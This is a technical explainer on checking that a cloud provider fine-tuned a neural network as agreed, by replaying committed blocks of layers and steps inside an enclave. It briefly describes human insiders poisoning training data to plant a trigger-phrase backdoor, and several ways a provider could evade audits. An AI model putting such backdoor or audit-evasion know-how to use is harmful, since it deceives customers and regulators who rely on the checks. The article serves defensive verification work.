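# Verifying neural-network training by re-executing recorded blocks in a trusted execution environment

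## What is being verified and what an enclave contributes

Training verification means checking that a company trained a neural network the way it agreed to. The common case is fine-tuning, in which a cloud company takes an existing model and trains it further on a customer's data. Suppose a customer pays for three epochs (full passes over the dataset) of fine-tuning on a proprietary model such as GPT or Gemini. The customer may not see the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The customer receives an invoice and an address for querying the finished model, and neither is evidence that the company ran three epochs.

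One family of methods verifies training by re-executing parts of it. The provider, the company that runs the training, uses its ordinary accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), saves some of the intermediate states and hands over short fingerprints of them. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), then repeats a sample of the work and compares the results. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. These methods assume that the provider may cheat. The client is the party that relies on the outcome, whether a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

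### The parties and their aims

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe AFTUNE, a system they built for the customer's situation. They assume the provider is dishonest or compromised, controls every machine and program outside the enclave, and knows how the check works. The customer wants to know that the provider used the agreed data, base model and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) to produce the result. An honest provider also benefits, because it cannot hand over its weights and needs some other evidence to show that it did the work.

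In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the client is a regulator. A company trains on people's records and promises differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one record. This requires capping each example's influence on each update and adding random noise. Noise makes the model worse, so the company has a motive to leave it out and claim the guarantee anyway. The regulator wants proof that the company added the noise, and must get it without seeing the records. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms for AI, distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, from verification, which gives grounds for believing that account.

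### Ways to cheat

The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to do less work. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a client pays for three epochs over 100,000 samples and gets one epoch over 50,000, which is a sixth of the computation. The model may still pass a rough test, with its weakness showing up on rare cases. A provider can also shorten batches or deviate from the agreed hyperparameter schedule.

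The provider can also save by starting from a weaker base model than the contract names, or by switching to a smaller one partway through.

Someone who alters the data or the weights usually wants to control the model's behaviour. A malicious employee could add examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, then delete those examples once training is over. Someone who does not know the phrase will not find this backdoor by testing. The employee could also edit the weights directly. In the regulator's case, the company can also skip the cap on each example's influence, shrink the noise, reuse old noise, change how it samples the data, or apply the privacy steps only some of the time.

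Tests on the finished model catch little of this. In an earlier scheme, vTune, the client plants a backdoor in the training data and checks the trained model for it. Jin and colleagues say this exposes only providers who skipped fine-tuning altogether. Checking the training process can catch more, but faithful training on bad data still produces a bad model. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020), an earlier enclave-based system, assumes that the dataset comes from an honest user.

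### One training step

Training repeats one operation many thousands of times. A training step takes a batch of examples, runs it forward through the model, measures the error, works backward to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, the forward pass at layer $l$ and step $t$ is

$$y_{l,t} = f_l(x_{l,t};\, \theta_{l,t}), \qquad x_{l+1,t} = y_{l,t},$$

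where $\theta_{l,t}$ are the layer's weights, $x_{l,t}$ its input and $y_{l,t}$ its output. These inputs and outputs are the activations. At the top of the model a loss function compares the final output with the correct answer and gives a single number, $\mathcal{L}_t$. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first. Each layer receives $\nabla y_{l,t}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, from the layer above, and computes

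$$\nabla x_{l,t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial x_{l,t}}, \qquad \nabla \theta_{l,t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial \theta_{l,t}}.$$

It passes $\nabla x_{l,t}$ down to the layer below and keeps $\nabla\theta_{l,t}$ for the update:

$$(\theta_{l,t+1},\, s_{l,t+1}) = U_\eta(\nabla\theta_{l,t};\; \theta_{l,t},\, s_{l,t}).$$

Here $U_\eta$ is the optimizer's update rule with hyperparameters $\eta$, and $s_{l,t}$ is the optimizer state, the values besides the weights that the optimizer carries from step to step. Plain gradient descent has no such state and sets $\theta_{l,t+1} = \theta_{l,t} - \eta\,\nabla\theta_{l,t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The popular AdamW optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state is twice the size of the weights.

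In these formulas, the starting weights and optimizer state, the batch, the hyperparameters and any random draws determine the result of a training step, so anyone who has them all can repeat the step and should get the same numbers up to rounding. Each kind of cheating therefore corresponds to a specific missing or incorrect value: skipped epochs are missing values of $t$, a cheaper base model is a wrong $\theta_0$, poisoned data is a wrong input to the first layer, and edited weights are a $\theta_{t+1}$ that the update rule does not produce.

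Each layer also depends on the rest of the model only through $x_{l,t}$ from below and $\nabla y_{l,t}$ from above, so saving those two makes it possible to repeat a few layers without loading the others. AFTUNE relies on this when it divides training into blocks of layers and steps.

### Hashes and commitments

Repeating a step is useless if the provider can rewrite the saved numbers before anyone checks them. Cryptographic hashes prevent that. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256). Changing a single bit of the data produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string.

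A commitment is a hash of a file that the provider hands over before the file itself. When the client later receives the file, it can recompute the hash to check that the file has not changed. The hash does not reveal the file in the meantime, which suits a provider that guards its weights. In AFTUNE, the provider publishes the hash of the base model before it signs any fine-tuning contract, when it has no particular client to cheat. The client computes the hashes of its own inputs and labels. The rest of the check starts from these fixed hashes. A regulator who may not see the training records cannot compute the input and label hashes on its own.

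A commitment does not guarantee that the committed data is correct, because a provider that trained on poisoned examples can still hash the resulting weights. Checking the training means redoing part of the computation, which requires the weights. The client may not have them, and the provider has an incentive to misreport them.

### The enclave and its attestation

An enclave fills this gap. The industry definition, in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), requires some assurance that outsiders, including the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the machine, cannot view or alter the data in use inside the enclave, or alter the code. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI describes the mechanism in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, decrypts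 data only as it reads it in, and encrypts the results as it writes them back. Intel's SGX protects a single process this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect whole virtual machines.

The client mainly needs the enclave to stop the provider from tampering with the checking program. Most buyers of enclave technology want to hide their data from a cloud company, but here the provider already has the weights and the saved states. The enclave's own keys must still be kept secret, because a provider that stole them could forge a favourable result. The client learns the result of the check without seeing the weights.

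The client checks that the enclave exists and runs the right program through remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which program is running. In the Consortium's account, the client opens a secure connection and sends a fresh challenge. The remote machine passes it to a trusted hardware component, which gathers measurements of the software and signs them together with the challenge. The client then checks the signature, compares the measurements with values it already trusts, and checks that the signed data contains its own challenge, which rules out an old report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standards document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates the "verifier" who appraises such evidence from the "relying party" who acts on the appraisal. A customer could therefore leave the appraisal to an auditor.

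According to ANSSI, the signed report contains a hash of the loaded code, the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier for the individual chip. The signing key is in the hardware, and the processor vendor has certified it. AFTUNE runs its checker on Gramine, software for running ordinary programs inside enclaves. Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning* describes another field in the report, 64 bytes long, that the program can fill with any data. The program typically writes the hash of a public key it has just generated, which lets the client tie later messages under that key to that enclave. Without some such link, a provider could show a genuine report from one enclave and run a doctored check somewhere else.

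An attestation report covers how a system started and leaves out a lot. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats a passed attestation as evidence that a system started with approved software in a genuine enclave, with the strength of that evidence depending on the enclave's design, how current the list of approved software is, and trust in the vendor. ANSSI points out that the host can add memory pages after the start, which the report does not measure, and that in rented virtual machines the cloud company often supplies the early boot code itself. The client also has to know beforehand which code hash to expect, and the signature remains valid even if the checking program has a bug.

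The attestation report does not cover the GPUs that ran the training or the files that the program reads after it starts. AFTUNE's checker therefore hashes whatever it loads and compares the hashes with the provider's commitments. Attestation identifies the checker, but everything the client learns about the training comes from what the checker does. Vendors do not promise that an enclave can withstand attacks by a provider with physical access to the machine.

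### Why the training stays outside

If attestation can identify a program, running the entire training program inside an enclave would remove the need for records and samples, but the measured slowdowns are too large for a job that occupies many GPUs for days. Jin and colleagues found that training ViT-Large, an image-recognition model, on 2,048 samples took 6.8 seconds on a GPU and 210.7 seconds in a CPU enclave, about 31 times as long. Ge and colleagues report smaller slowdowns of 8.0 to 9.2 times on language models and about 20 times on a small image dataset. Their GPU baseline includes the extra work of private training, which probably explains part of the difference.

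Memory is the harder limit, since the enclave in the AFTUNE experiments had 16 GB, the most its platform allowed. Eight billion weights at two bytes each would fill that, leaving no room for gradients or activations. Only ViT-Large, of the four test models, fitted.

Enclaves that extend to the GPU would remove much of the problem, but Ge and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, fully support them across CPU and GPU. The previous generation, the H100 and H200, has to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably, and older cards have no enclave. Data centres replace such equipment slowly. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a computation correct without revealing its inputs, need no trusted hardware, but Ge and colleagues put their overhead at more than a thousandfold even for models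 of ten million parameters.

These systems therefore let the provider train at full speed outside the enclave, but require it to leave evidence that it cannot later change. The enclave then re-executes a small part of the work. The client can't be certain that the training was done correctly, because the provider may have cheated in a part that the enclave didn't re-execute. The check usually can't require an exact match either, because GPUs and CPUs round differently. It has to accept small differences, and a provider can try to hide cheating within them.

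### Checking afterwards or during the run

In AFTUNE's preferred arrangement, training runs outside the enclave. The provider records states and commits to them during training, and the client chooses which blocks to re-execute after all the commitments have been made. A provider that cheats must therefore decide where to do so before it knows which blocks will be checked. The drawbacks are that the provider must store a large record and the client discovers fraud only after the computing time has been used.

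GOAT and the system of Ge and colleagues put the enclave into the training loop. The enclave supplies the randomness for each step and holds the authoritative copy of the weights. The GPU computes the gradients and sends them to the enclave, which applies the update and repeats the GPU's work for some steps chosen at random. Only the gradients need checking, because the update happens inside the enclave. Every step has to pass through the enclave's slow processor, but the repeated work need not delay training, since GOAT queues it while the GPU continues.

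A client of AFTUNE can also begin auditing the record before training ends. Jin and colleagues advise waiting where feasible, because a provider that watches when the enclave is busy may learn the client's auditing habits and cheat on blocks the client seems less likely to audit.

Jin and colleagues trace spot checks on outsourced computation to a 1999 paper by Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin on catching remote machines that skipped their tasks or invented the output. Volunteer computing later used tasks with known answers for a similar purpose. In machine learning, the Slalom system used enclaves to check inference, the running of a finished model. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues present GOAT, from October 2020, as the first system to check randomly chosen training steps inside an enclave. AFTUNE, from March 2026, checks a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, so the model no longer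 has to fit in the enclave's memory.

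## Recording a training run in blocks and committing to hashes

In AFTUNE, the provider saves what each group of layers receives from the rest of the model during training and gives the client hashes of these values. The disk space the record takes and the blocks the client can still check depend on how often the provider saves these values and which ones it later deletes.

### The grid of layers and steps

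AFTUNE groups the model's $L$ layers into layer blocks of $B_L$ consecutive layers, and the $T$ training steps into step blocks of $B_S$ consecutive steps. A block, the unit that the enclave re-executes, is one layer block during one step block, such as layers 9 to 12 during steps 17 to 24. A training run has $\lceil L/B_L\rceil \times \lceil T/B_S\rceil$ blocks, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $B_L=4$ and $B_S=8$, a run that trains a 32-layer model for 128 steps has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

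The provider records only what crosses a block's edges, the boundary states. For layers 9 to 12 during steps 17 to 24 these are:

- the activations entering layer 9 and leaving layer 12, at each of the eight steps;
- the gradients of the loss with respect to those same activations, at each of the eight steps;
- the weights and optimizer state of layers 9 to 12, once before step 17 and once after step 24.

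The enclave can recompute everything inside the block from the weights before step 17 and, for each step, the saved activations from layer 8 and the saved gradient from layer 13. For step 17, it runs the activations forward through the block's four layers, which produces all the activations in between and the output of layer 12. It then works backward from the saved gradient to compute the gradient for every weight in the block and the gradient to pass down to layer 8. The optimizer's update rule uses the weight gradients to produce the weights for step 18. The enclave repeats this process through step 24, using the saved activations and gradient for each step. It can compare its results with the remaining recorded boundary states, which are the output of layer 12, the gradient leaving layer 9 and the final weights.

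The record must include activations and gradients at every step, but weights only at the start and end. The activations and gradients entering a block can't be determined from inside it, because each step uses a new batch and the layers above and below are also changing. The block's weights depend only on their starting values and these incoming activations and gradients.

Neighbouring blocks share the tensor (an array of numbers) at their boundary. The activations leaving layer 12 are the activations entering layer 13, so the provider stores and hashes them once. The 32-layer model therefore needs nine recorded boundaries per step instead of sixteen. Sharing also stops a provider from ending one block with one tensor and starting the next with a different one. With separate copies, each block would pass its own check despite the mismatch.

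*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule without an enclave, using a committee of verifiers that replays parts of the training on GPUs. It divides the run by steps only. Each interval starts from the end state of the previous one, the first state must match the agreed base model, and the last must match the delivered model.

### Hashing the tensors

Reading a tensor of many millions of numbers through a hash function from start to finish would leave the GPU waiting. AFTUNE splits the job:

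1. Flatten the tensor into a single row of $n$ numbers and cut the row into $m=\lceil n/C\rceil$ chunks of $C$ numbers each.
2. Hash all the chunks in parallel on the GPU, one chunk per thread, to get $h_k = H(\text{chunk}_k)$.
3. On the CPU, join the chunk hashes in order and hash the result:

$$\text{hash}(X) = H(h_0 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_{m-1}).$$

Changing any number changes its chunk's hash and therefore the final hash. Swapping two different chunks also changes the final hash. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, cut into chunks of 3,072 numbers, gives 5,462 chunk hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total about 175 kilobytes, which a CPU can process with little work.

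Jin and colleagues tested chunks of 1,024 to 10,240 numbers on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion weights. The GPU was fastest at about 3,072 numbers per chunk, because larger chunks left it with too few threads to keep it busy. The CPU that does the checking got faster as chunks grew over the whole range, since it runs few threads anyway and fewer chunks mean less overhead.

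The provider and the enclave must use the same chunk size, even if different sizes suit them, because changing the chunk size changes the final hash. The size should probably be chosen to suit the GPU, because training stops while the GPU hashes, and hashing usually causes most of AFTUNE's slowdown. The enclave hashes only the blocks it checks.

Jin and colleagues also compared SHA-256 with BLAKE3, a newer hash function. BLAKE3 was faster on the CPU at every chunk size. On the GPU it was faster for chunks below 8,192 numbers, and above that the two were about equal. They attribute the loss of BLAKE3's advantage to its internal tree of intermediate results, which each thread has to keep copying in memory. Longer chunks require more copying, and GPU memory responds more slowly than a CPU's cache.

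The hashes take almost no space. If Llama-3.1-8B is counted as 32 layers and trained by plain gradient descent with the block sizes above, the run needs 18 hashes per step for activations and gradients, plus 32 per step-block boundary for the weights. The total is about 2,850 hashes, or 91 kilobytes, for a record of hundreds of gigabytes.

A provider can shrink the commitment further with a Merkle tree, which hashes the hashes in pairs and repeats this on the results until one hash, the root, remains. The provider publishes only the root. To show later that a tensor belonged to the record, it reveals the tensor and the hashes on the path to the root, a dozen for a record of this size.

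Some committed data is easy to guess, and then a plain hash gives it away: anyone can hash each candidate and look for a match. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, whose auditor replays fine-tuning steps on a GPU of its own, therefore add a salt, a random 256-bit number that the provider keeps secret until the audit. If $B_i$ is the record of step $i$ and $\omega_i$ its salt, the commitment is

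$$c_i = \text{BLAKE3}(B_i \,\|\, \omega_i).$$

The salts in their prototype are public, so the prototype doesn't yet provide this secrecy.

### How much the record takes up

The tensors behind the hashes are what fill the disks. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state at one step, and the provider may save one at only every $I_C$-th step-block boundary. Jin and colleagues give the total as

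$$\text{Storage} = \frac{\lceil T/B_S\rceil}{I_C}\,\bigl(|\theta|+|s|\bigr) + \bigl(\lceil L/B_L\rceil+1\bigr)\,T\,\bigl(|x|+|\nabla x|\bigr),$$

where the bars mean size on disk. The first term covers the checkpoints and the second the activations and gradients at the layer boundaries.

The measurement comes from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 samples with $B_L=4$ and $B_S=8$. At 16 samples per batch, the run has 128 steps, grouped into 16 step blocks.

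| Checkpoint interval $I_C$ | Checkpoints kept | Storage (GB) | Training time (s) | Time to prepare a block for checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 355.6 | 82.9 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 235.9 | 79.4 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 176.1 | 77.2 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 146.2 | 76.1 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 1 | 131.2 | 75.6 | 29.8 |

Each figure in the storage column is within 0.1 GB of a fixed 116.2 GB plus 14.96 GB per checkpoint. The fixed part is the activations and gradients. Each checkpoint contains only the weights, 8.03 billion of them at two bytes each (taking a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes), because these runs used plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, so a checkpoint should triple to about 45 GB, and two checkpoints plus the fixed part should take 206 GB, close to the 206.6 GB that Jin and colleagues measured.

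The formula is less accurate when the layer block size changes. It treats all boundary tensors as equally large, so halving $B_L$ to 2 should nearly double the fixed part, to more than 200 GB before any checkpoints. But the published total for $B_L=2$ and $B_S=4$ is only 201.0 GB, including checkpoints. The model's final output is probably the reason. Llama-3.1-8B passes 4,096 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) between layers, but its final output has a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. That one tensor would be larger than all the other boundary tensors combined, whatever the block size. If so, larger layer blocks save less disk space than the formula suggests.

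Saving fewer checkpoints doesn't reduce the fixed part of the record. This is clearest with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Its checkpoints are tiny, so going from $I_C=1$ to $I_C=8$ reduced the record only from 117.5 to 114.8 GB. The fixed part also grows by about 57 MB per sample. For the customer who pays for three epochs over 100,000 samples, it would total about 17 TB if the samples are of similar length.

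In schemes that replay the whole model, the provider needs to save only training states, because the verifier computes all the activations itself. Su and colleagues calculate the storage needed for a million steps that train 24.9 million weights of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. Saving the trained weights at every step takes 90.6 TiB, while saving them every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 GiB. But with these schemes, each verifier needs a GPU that can hold the model. AFTUNE stores a large number of activations so that an enclave too small to hold the model can still check it.

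### Saving fewer checkpoints

With $I_C=8$, the provider keeps only one in eight checkpoints, but the hashes of the weights at every block boundary stay in the record. If the client picks a block that starts at a boundary without a checkpoint, the provider goes back to the nearest earlier one, repeats the steps in between on its own GPUs, and gives the enclave the rebuilt weights. The last column of the table shows the worst-case preparation time. Beyond $I_C=8$, storage falls by another tenth and the preparation time doubles.

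The enclave accepts the rebuilt weights only if their hash matches the one from the original run, so the reconstruction must be bit-exact. A small rounding difference that the numerical comparison would tolerate produces a completely different hash. An honest provider could therefore be falsely rejected just because it changed a GPU driver between the training and the audit.

Jin and colleagues say AFTUNE runs on standard infrastructure, without deterministic hardware or changes to existing training software. This holds when the provider keeps all the checkpoints, but the 146.2 GB in their main results is for $I_C=8$, which depends on bit-exact reconstruction. Such reconstruction is easier for the provider than for the enclave, since the provider can use the same GPUs and software both times. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps under these conditions on models of 7 to 14 billion weights.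 Every step was bit-exact, though they had to train with slower, deterministic GPU routines.

Some layers use operations that have no deterministic version on some accelerators. AFTUNE puts these layers in a separate block and saves their checkpoint at every boundary. Neighbouring layers can still have sparse checkpoints, because the record contains the activations and gradients that passed between the blocks at every step, so obtaining them doesn't require reproducing the nondeterministic layers. Jin and colleagues needed this for DINOv2-Giant, an image model.

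The provider could also save only every $I_A$-th layer boundary. This works badly during training, because a block needs activations from below and a gradient from above. To prepare one block, the provider would have to recompute $2I_A+1$ consecutive blocks, including their forward passes, backward passes and weight updates. Jin and colleagues save all the boundaries during training and omit some only for inference, which has no backward pass.

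### Keeping only the hashes, or only the drawn blocks

A provider could go further and keep only the base model, the data and the hashes, regenerating boundary states when the client asks for them. Storage would be negligible, but a block from the last steps depends on all the earlier ones, so the provider would have to train the model a second time. One extra run is enough for any number of blocks, since the provider can save the requested states as it reaches them. However, that run doubles the GPU time and has to be bit-exact throughout.

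Another way to save space is to commit first, draw the blocks to check soon afterwards, and delete the others. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework in which scientists verify each other's training runs, takes this approach. The scientist divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and saves each segment's starting state, list of batches and final weights. After each epoch, the scientist puts the hashes into a Merkle tree and records the root on a public ledger. A random draw then picks segments, using a number that did not exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The scientist keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest.

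This kind of pruning keeps the original states, so it requires no reconstruction and suits providers that can't train bit-exactly. The disk still has to hold one full epoch at a time, plus the segments drawn so far. In the three-epoch example, a provider that recorded AFTUNE's boundary states this way would need nearly 6 TB at its peak instead of 17 TB, and less if it committed more often than once an epoch. The drawback is that a client who becomes suspicious of the first epoch a month later can't ask for another block from it.

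### What else the record must fix

Weights alone are not enough to resume training, so Xia and colleagues also save the optimizer's running averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the states of the CPU and GPU random-number generators, and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, the replay gives different numbers and an honest provider appears to have cheated. For instance, without the generators' states, a model that uses dropout (randomly switching off some activations during training) would switch off different activations in the replay.

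AFTUNE's checkpoints contain only the weights and the optimizer state, so everything else needed to re-execute a block has to come from a configuration that the client and the provider agree on before training starts. In the fullest such configuration, from Su and colleagues, the client publishes the optimizer, loss function, batch size, preprocessing, stopping rule, random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision, along with Merkle roots of the base model and the dataset. Both sides can then work out which samples belong to step 70,000 before the first step has run. AFTUNE also needs an agreed data order, because the client can hash the inputs to the first layer only if it knows which samples go into each batch.

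A dishonest provider could exploit some of these settings. If it can choose the seed after seeing the data, it can try several and keep the one it likes best, and Xia and colleagues list manipulated randomness among the attacks to expect. A provider could also save computation by using lower precision than it promised. Su and colleagues test one such attack, in which the provider computes in 16-bit numbers and stores the results in the promised 32-bit format.

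A bit-exact replay also depends on the hardware and the software versions. Xia and colleagues require the same type of accelerator and the same software on both sides, and they name the exact revisions of the model and dataset they used. The way a batch is split can also matter, because grouping the samples differently can change the rounding. In their main experiment, the GPU processed 32 samples as four groups of eight and added up the gradients.

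The hashes must also tie each step to its context. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, each step's record contains a fingerprint of the agreed configuration, the step number, hashes of the state before and after the step, the batch, and a link to the previous record. They tested removing some of these fields to see which changes would go undetected. Without the configuration's fingerprint, a provider could swap the base model unnoticed. Without the batch field, it could train on data outside the agreed dataset, and without the checkpoint's hash, it could forge the last block's checkpoint. In each case the remaining hashes still matched because they covered everything except the value the provider had changed.

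### Why the commitments come before the choice of blocks

The provider has to commit to hashes before the client chooses which blocks to check. Without commitments, a provider that skipped most of the training could still pass. If the client asked for layers 9 to 12 during steps 17 to 24, the provider could take some plausible weights, run eight steps correctly on the spot, and hand over a block that passes every check. It could do the same for any other single block. Commitments prevent this because the block has to match hashes handed over earlier, including the ones it shares with its neighbours. If the provider committed after the client's choice, it could compute the chosen blocks properly and invent hashes for the others.

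In AFTUNE, the client uses its own private randomness to choose which blocks to re-execute. The provider must submit the hashes for all the layer blocks of a step block together, since each layer block depends on the ones above and below it.

Xia and colleagues make the order of events explicit. Each step's commitment includes a link to the one before, so dropping or reordering a step changes all the later commitments. At the end, the provider publishes a seal that contains the last link, a Merkle root over all the steps, the number of steps and a hash of the final weights. After the auditor acknowledges the seal, the protocol picks the steps to check by combining the last link with the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. Outsiders can then verify that neither side influenced the choice. The protection fails if the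 provider can prepare several seals and submit the one that leads to the most convenient steps being checked. The prototype uses random numbers generated on the auditor's machine instead of a beacon.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) uses the commitments themselves to choose which updates to check. The record of each update contains short summaries of the weights, optimizer state and batch from before the update, followed by summaries of the resulting weights and optimizer state. Hashing these entries with some further values gives a number between 0 and 1, and the update is checked if the number is below a set threshold. The decision can therefore be made right after each step. But a provider that can compute the number by itself can make small changes to a dishonest step until the number is above the threshold. To guard against this, Su and colleagues hash the commitments together with a public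 random value that appears only after the provider has posted them.

A commitment is also useless if the provider has lost or deleted the data behind it. Xia and colleagues reject a run when the provider can't produce a requested state, because a cheating provider could otherwise claim a disk failure whenever the client picked a bad block. If the auditor's own program crashes, the result is "inconclusive" and doesn't count against the provider.

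## Re-executing one recorded block inside the enclave

After the provider hands over its hashes, the client can choose a block and have the enclave re-execute it. Suppose the client chooses layers 9 to 12 during steps 17 to 24. The enclave must check whether the provider's files for this block are the ones the provider committed to, and whether eight correct training steps lead from the starting weights to the final ones.

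### The procedure

In AFTUNE, the check runs in this order:

1. The client attests the enclave and opens an encrypted connection to the program inside. It sends the position of the block, the committed hashes, the agreed hyperparameters and the tolerance, which is the largest difference it accepts between recorded and replayed numbers.
2. The enclave loads the weights and optimizer state of layers 9 to 12 from before step 17. It hashes them and returns "fail" if any hash differs from the commitment.
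3. For step 17, it loads the recorded activations and gradients at the block's two edges and checks their hashes in the same way.
4. It runs the activations from layer 8 forward through the four layers and compares its result with the recorded output of layer 12.
5. It runs the recorded gradient from layer 13 backward through the four layers. This gives the gradients for the block's weights and the gradient leaving layer 9, which it compares with the recorded one.
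6. It applies the optimizer, using the agreed learning rate, to get the weights and optimizer state for step 18.
7. It repeats items 3 to 6 through step 24. Then it loads the recorded final weights and optimizer state, checks their hashes and compares them with its own.
8. It returns "pass" or "fail".

The comparisons measure the difference between two tensors relative to their size. If $y$ is a recorded tensor and $\hat y$ the enclave's own result, the enclave accepts when

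$$\frac{\lVert \hat y - y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert} \le \tau,$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries and $\tau$ is the tolerance. A suitable $\tau$ depends mainly on the number format and the size of the block.

The committed hashes should come from the client. If the enclave read them from the provider's disk, the provider could replace a file and its hash together.

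For four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the enclave must hold about 2 GB of a 15 GB checkpoint, plus the activations and gradients. Jin and colleagues assume that each individual weight array fits in the enclave's memory, and they know of no model that breaks this assumption on their hardware.

The record has no weights for steps 18 to 23, so the enclave carries its own forward from step to step, and small rounding differences can build up over the block. The algorithm printed by Jin and colleagues compares weights inside the loop over steps, where the comparison can only work on the last step. If a provider edits the weights after step 20, the recorded outputs of layer 12 will still not match the enclave's from step 21 onward.

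The printed algorithm accepts a tensor if its hash appears anywhere among the block's committed hashes. Implemented literally, it would let a provider train on the same batch eight times. The provider would commit to the correct hashes for all eight batches, then load the first batch at every step of the audit, and each check would pass because that batch's hash is on the list. The enclave should instead compare each tensor with the hash for its exact layer and step.

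The algorithm loads the recorded gradient for every block, but the gradient for the model's top block comes from the loss rather than from a layer above. The enclave should therefore compute it from the client's labels. Otherwise, a provider could train towards wrong labels and record the resulting gradients.

The enclave returns only the verdict, which keeps the weights secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes the same approach for enforcing rules on large training runs, with a trusted cluster of chips in place of an enclave. The cluster checks that the developer's inputs match the reported hashes, re-executes a segment, and outputs "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

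An investigator would want to know which comparison failed and at which step. A wrong hash can come from a damaged disk, or from starting weights that an honest provider could not rebuild bit-exactly, whereas a large numerical difference suggests a problem in the computation itself. The enclave could report these details without revealing any weights.

### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show what each check catches. The model multiplies its input by $w$, and the loss is half the squared error. The weight starts at $w=0.5$, the input is $x=2$, the target is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1.

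The forward pass gives $y = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is 2 too low, so the loss is $\tfrac12(1-3)^2 = 2$. In the backward pass, the gradient with respect to the output is $1-3=-2$, and the gradient with respect to the weight is $-2 \times 2 = -4$. The update is then

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.5 - 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.9.$$

The enclave computes 0.9. What it finds on the provider's disk depends on what the provider did.

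| What the provider did | Weight it committed to | Weight in the file at the audit | Hash of the file | Difference from the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained honestly on a GPU | 0.9000001 | 0.9000001 | matches | 0.00001% |
| Skipped the update | 0.5 | 0.5 | matches | 80% |
| Skipped the update and edited the file later | 0.5 | 0.9 | does not match | 0% |

The honest provider's GPU rounded slightly differently from the enclave, but the difference is far below any reasonable tolerance. The provider's file also still has the hash the provider committed to, so it passes both checks.

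The provider that skipped the update also has a file that matches its commitment, because it committed to the wrong number, so only the replay detects the error. If this provider learns that the client has chosen the block, it can compute the correct value, 0.9, and put it in the file. The replay then matches the file, but the file's hash no longer matches the commitment. The audit therefore needs both the replay and the hash check.

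A provider that skips steps can save old weights under a new step number and hash them properly, as in the second row of the table, so matching hashes do not prove that training took place. Jin and colleagues overstate what the hashes prove. They argue that such a provider must invent hashes for blocks it never computed, which hash matching rejects outright, and that the existence of the commitments already proves that training took place. Both claims hold only for a provider that has no files that match its hashes.

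Hash checks catch cheating on their own when the provider cannot change the expected hashes at that point. The client hashes the training data, so altered examples fail the check before any computation starts. The provider published a hash of the base model earlier, so starting from a weaker model of the same shape also fails.

The 80% in the table also depends on the large learning rate. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with a rate of 0.00001. At that rate, the new weight in the example would be 0.50004, and a skipped update would differ from the replay by only 0.008% of the weight's size. *SciCheck* instead divides the difference by how far the weights moved during the replayed segment. On that scale, a skipped update differs by 100% at any learning rate, but ordinary rounding errors also look larger when the weights have barely moved.

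### Which tensors to hash

The procedure above hashes only the stored tensors and compares the recomputed tensors with them by size of difference. Hashing the recomputed tensors instead would reject honest providers, because even a tiny numerical difference produces an unrelated hash. In the example, the enclave would compute 0.9, whose hash does not match the commitment to 0.9000001, although the two numbers are only two representable values apart in the 32-bit number format.

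The description of AFTUNE is inconsistent about whether the enclave checks hashes only of stored data or also of the values it recomputes. In their overview, Jin and colleagues use hashes to confirm that nobody has tampered with the stored data, then re-execution to confirm that the computation was honest. Their printed algorithm follows this for activations, which it hashes as it loads them, before any replay. After the optimizer step, however, the instruction is to "verify hashes and numerical correctness for updated parameters and optimizer states", and the updated parameters at that point are the ones the enclave has just computed. The section on checking a finished model's answers explicitly compares "recomputed activations and their hashes" with the record.

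The sensible reading of those two passages is that the enclave loads and hashes the provider's recorded final weights, and separately measures how far its own weights are from them. If the enclave followed the passages literally, the tolerance would be pointless, because any difference it allowed would already have failed the hash comparison. The system would then need deterministic software to run on ordinary hardware, but Jin and colleagues say it runs there without such software.

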